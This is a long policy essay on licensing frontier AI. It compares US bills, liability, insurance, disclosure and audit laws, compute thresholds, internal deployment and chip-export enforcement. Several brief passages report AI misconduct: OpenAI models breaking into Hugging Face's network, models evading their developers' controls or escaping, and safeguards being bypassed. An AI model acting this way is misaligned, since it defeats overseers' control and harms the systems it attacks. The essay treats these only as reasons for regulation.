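Limits on inputs, such as computing power or the number of AI agents doing research, are easier to check in advance. But they could repeat the mistake of the blue whale unit, because a company with a better algorithm could stay within its computing limit and still build a much more capable model. CAISI would probably have to use both kinds of limit, with the input limit to slow the company down and regular tests during training to detect unexpected gains in capability.

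Under these limits, a company could start a training run without asking permission, so they would not amount to a training licence. But they would apply to a stage of development before release, which approval at release does not cover.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, most of the rules would start in September 2028. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If it does, the rules on growth would start after the self-improvement they were meant to control.

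The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but at first without the government evaluators and standards that the rest of the bill provides. Some delay is reasonable because the government has to hire the evaluators and write the standards, steps that India's ministry skipped in 2024. But incident reporting needs much less preparation than testing, so Congress could start it sooner.

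### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft that Politico published on 16 October. To be blocked, a model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The damage and casualty thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the list of dangers is shorter and omits chemical weapons.

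If Heron's evaluators found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to prepare its own case and take it to a federal court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. The government would very probably lose if its only evidence were a partial answer about biological weapons.

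Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a model harder to block than it is under existing law.

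The draft's rules for evaluators are another weakness. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would register without meeting any federal standard. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could correct the problem. But Hashim credits the draft with better rules on company security than the FRONTIER Act, and with ways of dealing with escaped models and automated research.

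Anthropic told Politico that these were "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promised revision.

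Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved, since one letter from Lutnick had taken its models off the market in June. But a court can also check the government's power after the government acts. A law could let the commerce secretary suspend a model for a few days and require a judge to review the evidence before the suspension could continue. The developer would lose some sales if the secretary was wrong, but officials could stop a dangerous model from spreading without first petitioning a court. The judge should also weigh the harm on both sides.

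### Prospects

None of these proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help Schiff, Trahan and the two Democrats behind the SAFE AI Act get hearings and votes.

The three bills will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds majorities in both houses to override his veto. His June order disclaimed any mandatory licence. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Trump may also find its power to block easier to accept than the MONITOR Act's licence, though the limits on growth could remove that advantage.

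## Licensing compared with liability, disclosure and audits

Most activities that can hurt people need no licence. A cyclist who carelessly knocks down a pedestrian has to pay damages, which gives cyclists a reason to ride carefully. The economist Steven Shavell asked in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) when this kind of liability is enough and when the state should impose safety rules in advance. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

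### The case for permission first

Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the developer has only $20 billion in assets, and a court cannot make it pay more than it has, so it expects to pay 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million. If removing the risk costs $500 million, the precautions are worth taking for society, but the developer saves money by skipping them.

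The developer might also never face a lawsuit. If someone uses a model to help design a virus, investigators may not find out which model it was. With a 50 percent chance of escaping suit, the developer's expected payment falls to $100 million. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the general formula for the expected payment as p × q × min(h, y), where p is the chance of an accident, q the chance of a lawsuit afterwards, h the harm and y the company's assets.

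When injurers are unlikely to be held liable, courts can sometimes correct for this by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if half of all polluters escape liability, a court can charge the others double. This does not help when an AI developer cannot afford even the ordinary damages.

Ramseyer argues that Tokyo Electric built its reactors at Fukushima as it did because it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown. Huge earthquakes and tsunamis hit that coast every century, so the danger was foreseeable. The Japanese government had licensed the plant, so Fukushima also shows that a licence does not make up for weak liability if the licensing authority requires too little.

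The argument is weaker for the richest developers. Google could probably pay $100 billion, and the owners of any valuable AI company would lose a lot if a disaster destroyed its business. The argument is stronger for a small company that publishes a model's weights, and for harm so great that no company could pay for it.

Companies usually know the risks of their own products better than officials do, which favours liability. In Shavell's model, a regulator who cannot tell dangerous companies from safe ones has to set the same standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. But the government may know things that developers do not, such as which terrorist groups are trying to make biological weapons. Shavell extends the model to cover this and finds that companies that underestimate such a danger take even less care. Officials could warn the developers, though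 some of the information would be too secret to share.

Two further arguments for licensing are specific to AI, or at least unusually strong for it. One is that some mistakes are permanent. Damages cannot compensate people who died in a pandemic, and nobody can recall published weights. By contrast, an authority that wrongly refuses a model can approve it a month later. The delay does harm, as it does with drugs, but the authority can end it.

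The other is competition. Suppose two companies would both like three more months to test their models. If only one waits, it loses $2 billion in sales. Waiting would reduce its expected damages by at most $200 million, so both companies release their models now. If both had to wait for a licence, neither would lose much to the other. The whaling captains had the same problem. A licence that applied to only one of the two companies would make matters worse, because customers would go to the company that had done less testing.

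### What lawsuits can catch

A licensing authority tests a model for the dangers on its list. Once millions of people use the model, some will suffer harm that was not on the list, and they will know about it before any official does. Shavell counts liability's use of victims' information as one of its main advantages.

Lawsuits can also go into more detail than inspections, because an inspector has to check every company while a court examines a company's conduct only after something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) shows that this makes negligence law cheaper to enforce than regulation, so courts can look more closely at each case. Individual cases are still expensive, and he estimates that victims and defendants together spend at least a dollar on the process for every dollar a victim receives.

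Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it was careless, so a court has to decide what a careful developer would have done. Nobody has settled this for frontier models, and a court would find it particularly hard to judge whether a company had done enough safety research. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm its model causes, however careful it was, so the court does not have to define adequate care. This makes strict liability attractive while the science of AI safety is immature, but only for harm the developer can afford to pay for.

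### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could address the limit on assets by requiring developers to buy insurance. Shavell (2005) analyses such requirements, which already exist for driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking. If the developer in the example had to insure against the full $100 billion, an insurer with the same estimate of the risk would charge roughly $1 billion. It would charge much less if the developer took the $500 million precautions, so the developer would have a reason to take them.

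An insurer can also raise the premium slightly when a model becomes slightly more dangerous, whereas a licensing authority mostly has to either approve or refuse. But if the insurer can't see how careful the developer is, the policy makes the developer less careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident.

Insurers also probably would not sell $100 billion of cover for a risk with no history. In the 1950s the American nuclear industry argued that a major accident could exhaust all the insurance available, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability. If no insurer will cover frontier models, compulsory insurance would in effect ban them. If only two or three insurers will, they would in effect decide who gets a license, but they would answer to shareholders. A public authority can also consider harm above the policy's limit, which an insurer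 has no financial reason to consider.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a model. No official has to approve these documents.

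The law gives the state some information that a release licence would not. Every three months, a large developer must normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers to the attorney general without losing their jobs. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody could die or suffer serious injury. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

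Disclosure laws cover only the incidents they define as reportable. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's network, California's SB 53 did not apply, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now calls the gap a mistake. Regulators should hear about near misses because they can learn from them before anybody dies. The draft Great American AI Act would not have required actual harm for an incident to count, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

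The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Because the state punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks, a company that promises little faces little risk of a fine. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up stronger safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

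New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act resembles SB 53, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million after the first violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

One part of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* looks like a licence. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the requirement is closer to ordinary registration, because the statement need only list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act does not mention a power to refuse a complete statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

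### European duties without approval

The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure but does not require a licence. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks but does not have to wait for a reply. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

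These duties continue as the model changes, so they suit a product that its developer updates every few weeks. A licence for one version could soon be out of date. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, enough to affect its decisions. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but it would usually act after release, which is too late for an open-weight model.

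### Audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first of the three states to require independent audits. From January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

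An auditor can discover whether a company does what it promised. A company might say in its licence application that only 40 employees can copy its model's weights. A year later, an auditor could check the access records and find that 400 can. A licensing authority without inspectors would not learn this until the next application, if at all.

But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the Illinois auditors check companies against the companies' own standards. A developer could get a perfect report for following a weak plan, whereas a licensing authority could reject the plan. There may also be too few competent auditors. A draft of California's SB 53 would have delayed compulsory audits until 2030 to give auditing, which a State Assembly analysis called a "nascent industry", time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement, and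 New York's legislators removed theirs during negotiations.

### Competing private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to set and check safety standards. Developers could join one voluntarily, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users did with their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which later supported the FRONTIER Act's similar system of licensed evaluators.

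Ball's main objection to a single government regulator is that too many interests would try to influence it. AI companies would want rules that suited them, and so would doctors, lawyers and teachers who feared competition from AI. Lawyers, for example, could lobby for a rule requiring a human lawyer to review any legal advice from a chatbot. Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a competent agency, citing BIS, which enforces chip export controls with old computers and too little money. A letter from BIS took Fable 5 off the market a year later.

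With several regulators, each can try a new test without waiting for the others, whereas a single authority that overlooks a problem overlooks it in every model. But developers might choose the least demanding regulator. To prevent this, Ball would have the government oversee the private regulators, so the proposal still needs some competent officials.

The protection from lawsuits is a more basic difficulty, because it removes the developer's financial incentive to prevent harm. That incentive was already weak for a $100 billion disaster, worth $200 million in the earlier example, but it was at full strength for $5 billion of fraud, which the developer could pay for. A developer that does not expect to lose lawsuits also has little reason to join, whereas a licence would apply even to a reckless company that stayed out.

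### What an authority would have to measure

Approval is good evidence that a model is safe only if the authority would have refused a dangerous one. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. If the authority's tests catch half of these and pass every safe model, it approves 95 models, five of them dangerous. The chance that an approved model is dangerous falls only from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If the tests catch nine of the ten, it falls to about 1 percent. The certificate would be the same in either case, and the public could not easily tell how good the tests were.

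To do its job well, an authority would have to measure what a model can do when skilled people try to get the most out of it, how long its safeguards hold against determined attackers, and how hard the weights are to steal. It would also need to know how much the model adds to what people can already do, and then estimate the harm from all this.

A licensing authority could do some of this now. Testers can establish that a model finds software flaws, and security experts can try to break into a developer's network. Safeguards are harder to judge, as the Fable 5 bypass showed. No one can currently take the last step, which is to estimate the probability of catastrophe reliably. An authority could honestly certify that a developer guards its weights well and that good testers failed to find certain dangers, but not that the model is safe.

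This is a serious objection to licensing, but it also applies to several of the alternatives. Insurers, private regulators and auditors who judged a model's safety would need much the same tests. Disclosure and strict liability need these tests least.

Refusals would also often delay an AI capability rather than prevent it. Ball expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so more developers could soon build what the authority had refused. The delay would still be useful if, for example, hospitals and banks used it to repair their software.

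### Starting with simple conditions

Supporters of licensing can reply that an authority could issue the first licences without a good estimate of catastrophic risk. It could begin with conditions that inspectors can check today, such as secure weights, access for outside testers and prompt incident reports, and add harder ones as the tests improve. New York could do this by letting its regulator refuse a disclosure statement and by requiring the statement to include more than an address. Congress built American drug law in similar steps.

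Shavell's model gives this reply some support. Suppose one company could do $1 billion of harm and another $9 billion, and the regulator cannot tell which is which. A rule designed for the average of $5 billion makes the first company spend too much on precautions and is too weak for the second. If both are also liable, the second has reason to do more than the rule requires, so the regulator can relax the rule and the first company wastes less money. Using both methods is therefore better than using either alone.

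But this works only if the second company can pay. If it has few assets or is unlikely to be sued, it will do only the minimum required, and the regulator should set the same strict rule it would set without liability. A simple licence with liability is therefore reasonable for moderate harm. For catastrophes, which are the main reason for having a licence, the conditions need to be strict from the start or soon after.

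Governments are often slow to tighten rules. Congress twice strengthened drug law only after a disaster, and the IWC took years to follow its scientists' advice. A licensing law could include the later steps from the start so that they don't depend on another disaster, much as Illinois gave developers about 18 months to prepare for audits. The law could require the authority to set a minimum standard for safeguards by a fixed date, and allow a delay only if the authority published its reasons and the legislature agreed.

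## What should require a licence

Licence conditions only bind developers that need a licence, so legislators have to choose a trigger, the fact about a model or a company that makes a licence necessary. It could be the amount of computation used in training, the model's abilities in tests, the developer's spending or what people use the model for. Legislators also have to decide when the developer must stop and wait for permission.

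### Training compute

Most laws and bills on frontier AI use training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A language model reads its training text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. For every token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. (In many recent models only some of the parameters work on each token, and only those count towards N.)

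Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training will take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is between the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and California's threshold of 10^26.

Experts disagree widely about where the threshold should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them specify the number of operations above which they would ban training, and these limits range from 10^24 to 10^27. The strictest proposal would ban training the model in the example, while the two most permissive would allow it with a licence or monitoring.

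### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a model as good as the one in the example will take 1.2 × 10^25 operations after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. After about 14 months, training it will take less computation than the European threshold, though the model will be just as dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same rate to estimate that a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

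Several recent estimates are higher than threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at about sixfold a year, though its figures range from no fall to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the truth is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the example model would drop below the European threshold in about seven months. At the rate given by one calculation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it would do so in under four.

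Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a lower rate of about 2.5-fold a year, though it mainly reflects the cost of running models rather than training them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past gains to two changes in how developers build and train models, and finds much bigger gains in large training runs than in small ones. A small laboratory may therefore benefit less than the averages suggest. But even at 2.5-fold a year, the example model would drop below the threshold in about 17 months, and legislatures rarely amend a law that quickly.

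According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models, including many that are no longer near the frontier. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which dates from 2023.

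These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it exempts ordinary models from the rules, but also more of the efficient, dangerous ones. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and mentions better algorithms as a reason. As of April, the Commission had not committed to doing so. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would allow only increases.

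### Computation that the threshold misses

A compute threshold works best if a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 by more than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, as measured on a scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks.

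The rules for counting computation can decide whether a developer needs a licence. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10^24 operations and reinforcement learning adds 20 percent. The model is over the European threshold of 10^25 only if both stages count, for a total of 1.08 × 10^25. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists harder questions, such as whether to count failed training runs or the computation another model used to write the training data. Legislators could answer all of these, but developers would still have an incentive to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

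Computation after training can matter as much as computation during training. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a developer that runs the 400-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens a day will use as much computation in 45 days as it did to train the model. Many models give better answers when they use more computation on each question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 operations of training might then need only 10^24. None of the regimes Ansari compares attaches any duty to this later computation.

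*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests adding a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models whose later training lets them benefit from long thinking. Since nearly all frontier developers now train models this way, the lower threshold would in practice become the main one. Counting the computation during use instead would be difficult because, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out, several parties can share the work, and an agent that keeps learning makes training hard to separate from use.

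### Laws that measured the wrong thing

Many laws rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what legislators care about. LawAI uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where the proxy stops serving this purpose. An imperfect proxy can still be useful. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it more easily than an order to drive safely.

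New technology often means that a proxy no longer matches what a law was meant to cover. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties to the music industry. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape, and the law's definition of a musical recording excluded anything on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court held that the law did not apply, because the player copied its files from a computer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a missile that would follow an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit.

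The blue whale unit and Britain's original definition of an embryo were similar failures. LawAI recommends frequent reviews and a clear statement of purpose in the law itself. A statement of purpose can help judges interpret a word according to what legislators meant, as British judges did with cloned embryos. It is less likely to help with a number, because a judge could hardly decide that 10^26 operations also means 10^25 operations with a better algorithm.

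### Tested capability and type of use

A trigger based on dangerous abilities, which Altman preferred in 2023, would avoid the need for a proxy. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the authority would have to rely on forecasts to use this trigger for a training licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

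Deciding which models need a licence by comparing them with their rivals is also problematic. The Center for American Progress, in an article on the Trump administration's voluntary framework, quotes a definition of models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means the day someone wrote the definition, it will eventually cover mediocre models. If it means the day of the test, a model that can help make a biological weapon will fall outside the definition once its rivals surpass it.

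A capability trigger probably works best as a second step. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think tank's proposal for compulsory review before release, defines frontier models by both the volume of training and capability. A law could use compute to decide which developers must allow testing, and the test results to decide which of them need a licence. A developer above the compute threshold could not then avoid the licence requirement by choosing not to test its model.

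Rules based on use work well for dangers that the user can see and control, such as those from a hospital's choice of diagnostic software. They are poorly suited to frontier risks, because a bank that buys a model cannot tell whether training has made it deceptive. They can also apply surprisingly widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill covering AI systems that affected decisions about jobs. Under the bill, a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write a risk plan, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

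### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, propose that the law cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no revenue condition. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, and mention options ranging from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

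The argument for company-wide rules rests on a comparison between banks and drug companies. What a drug company does after shipping a pill does not usually make that pill more dangerous, whereas one failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, since they keep changing their models and connecting them to other systems. Company-wide rules can also cover dangers that no model test would find, such as an employee sabotaging the monitoring software or a foreign government using a stolen training method to build its own model.

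The authors expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, which may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, as fast as training compute that doubles every six months. Legislators would still find it easier to tell whether a spending trigger covered the right companies, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their spending.

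A developer might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Cheap imitation is a harder problem. If a company that spends $50 million can eventually build a model that helps terrorists make a virus, the $1 billion trigger will not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. A law could narrow the gap by covering any company that spends enough or has trained a model above a compute threshold.

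### ControlAI's three licences

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit plans for reducing the model's risks and shutting it down. A data centre would need a compute licence if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and would have to track its hardware and check its customers' identities. A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically if the product did not significantly increase the model's abilities.

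The compute licence would cover fairly small operators. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so about 100 of them would reach the limit. Those 100 chips would take more than three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The low limit would make it harder to divide a large run among many small data centres, but many universities and ordinary businesses would also need a licence.

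ControlAI has since moved from licences towards prohibition. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime in Britain, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop superintelligence or automate AI research. Developers would also have to take precautions against improving certain "precursor skills", including hacking and manipulating people. Companies now sell models partly for their skill at finding software flaws, so this requirement would stop some existing work. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament in September 2026, but Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

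### Before training or before internal use

The choice of what triggers a licence requirement limits when an authority can require permission. Before training, the authority can judge little except the developer's precautions, so it has little basis for refusing a careful developer.

The campaign group ARI's blueprint for a federal law would not require a licence for training. Instead, a developer would file its plans 45 days before using a new model internally. Outside experts would have to confirm the developer's test results before internal use and again before release, and the government could go to court to stop internal use or release. Before internal use, the authority would have a finished model to examine, and the company's staff would not yet depend on it.

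Internal use can be riskier than public use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that employees often work with versions of a model that do not refuse harmful requests, and may let a model change the company's code or start training runs. A customer's chatbot normally has no such access. If the model is also doing AI research, a hidden fault could affect the models it helps to build or the software that monitors it. A licence required only at release would not cover internal use before then.

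Models that do AI research could also speed up progress before regulators could respond. In Tadepalli's model, better AI takes over more research tasks, while greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research. If capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff. This happened in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against treating the figure as a probability. Even a weaker version would reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, so a compute threshold would go out of date faster.

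Existing laws cover internal use unevenly. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws mentioned it but left important terms such as "extensively" undefined. They think the EU's AI Act probably applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use, unless the system exists only for scientific research. The code of practice under that Act lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes requiring developers to report on this automation quarterly and whenever it changes materially.

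A licensing law would need to define when internal use begins, because researchers try out a model throughout its training. ControlAI's bill treats AI research as automated if the AI system substantially shapes the goals or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A law could use this definition to let staff test a model freely but require permission before it did automated research.

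### At release and after upgrades

Releasing open weights needs the strictest check because no later decision can reverse it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further, which Ansari says removes the safeguards built into the model.

An authority should therefore test an open-weight model without its safeguards, and allow for what people might add to it later. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack today may be able to next year with better tools and more time to think. The developer could first offer the model only on its own computers for several months. This would not reveal everything, but it would let the authority learn from real use before making a permanent decision.

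Most upgrades are too small to justify a new licence. Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes chips that could perform only a fixed amount of training or use before needing new permission. If that amount were small enough, the authority would be renewing permission almost continuously. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid defining a "new model". In one version of their plan, a developer would report on its models' abilities at regular intervals and whenever it made a decision likely to increase those abilities substantially.

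The same approach could work for licences if the authority, not the developer, decided which increases were substantial. It should compare each version with the last one it examined, because small upgrades add up. Ten updates that each raise a model's score by 3 percent raise it by 34 percent together, even if none would have needed a new licence by itself.

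## Enforcement within and across borders

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that malicious developers would train without a licence. To catch them, a government would have to monitor data centres, including smaller and smaller ones as training became cheaper.

They had good figures for the fall in costs. Training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, took 384 chips and 60 days to train. At the cloud prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, that comes to $0.8 million to $2.3 million, and they estimated the true cost was below $1 million. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most. They accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be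 more practical, but thought a government would need extraordinary powers to enforce it unless every capable developer cooperated.

This argument is convincing for any fixed level of ability, but less so for the frontier, where training has become more expensive. Terrorists would ignore a licensing law, but they cannot afford to train a frontier model. The companies that can afford it have offices and shareholders and use a lot of electricity, so an authority could probably keep track of them. It could not stop a smaller group from building an equally capable model several years later.

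### Following the chips

Suppose a company secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days. Developers often get around 40 percent of a chip's maximum speed, so the company would need about 29,000 H100 chips, which might cost $900 million. The chips would use around 40 megawatts of power, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

An authority could start with the chip makers' sales records. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that at many steps of the chip supply chain, only one to three companies can do the work. Nuclear equipment is harder to track, because each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If every advanced chip had a registered serial number and sellers had to report each sale, an authority would know who had bought 29,000 of them.

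However, a sales record shows who bought a chip but not where it is now. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the best-known recent example. According to a CNN investigation summarised in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), it went in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. American export rules forbid selling many of these chips to China without a licence.

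*Chinese electronics CEO indicted over claims he worked with Megaspeed* (Haslam, December 2026) reports the first indictment to directly allege that Megaspeed was involved in smuggling. American prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao, who owns a Chinese electronics company, of working with Megaspeed to finance AI servers and help ship them to China. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) describes the alleged operation as worth billions of dollars. No court has tested these claims yet.

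Smuggling allegations extend beyond Megaspeed. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers allegedly used shell companies and false paperwork. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that American officials also found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. A developer with 140,000 H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks, but the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers.

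Chip smuggling mainly affects enforcement between countries. An American developer that wanted to avoid a training licence could buy its chips legally, so the authority would have to find out how it was using them.

### Cloud reports, power and inspections

Companies that rent out computing power could tell the authority when a customer used enough for a large training run. This would catch a developer that rented all its chips from one provider under its own name. A developer could avoid detection by dividing the work among several providers, or by using its own data centre.

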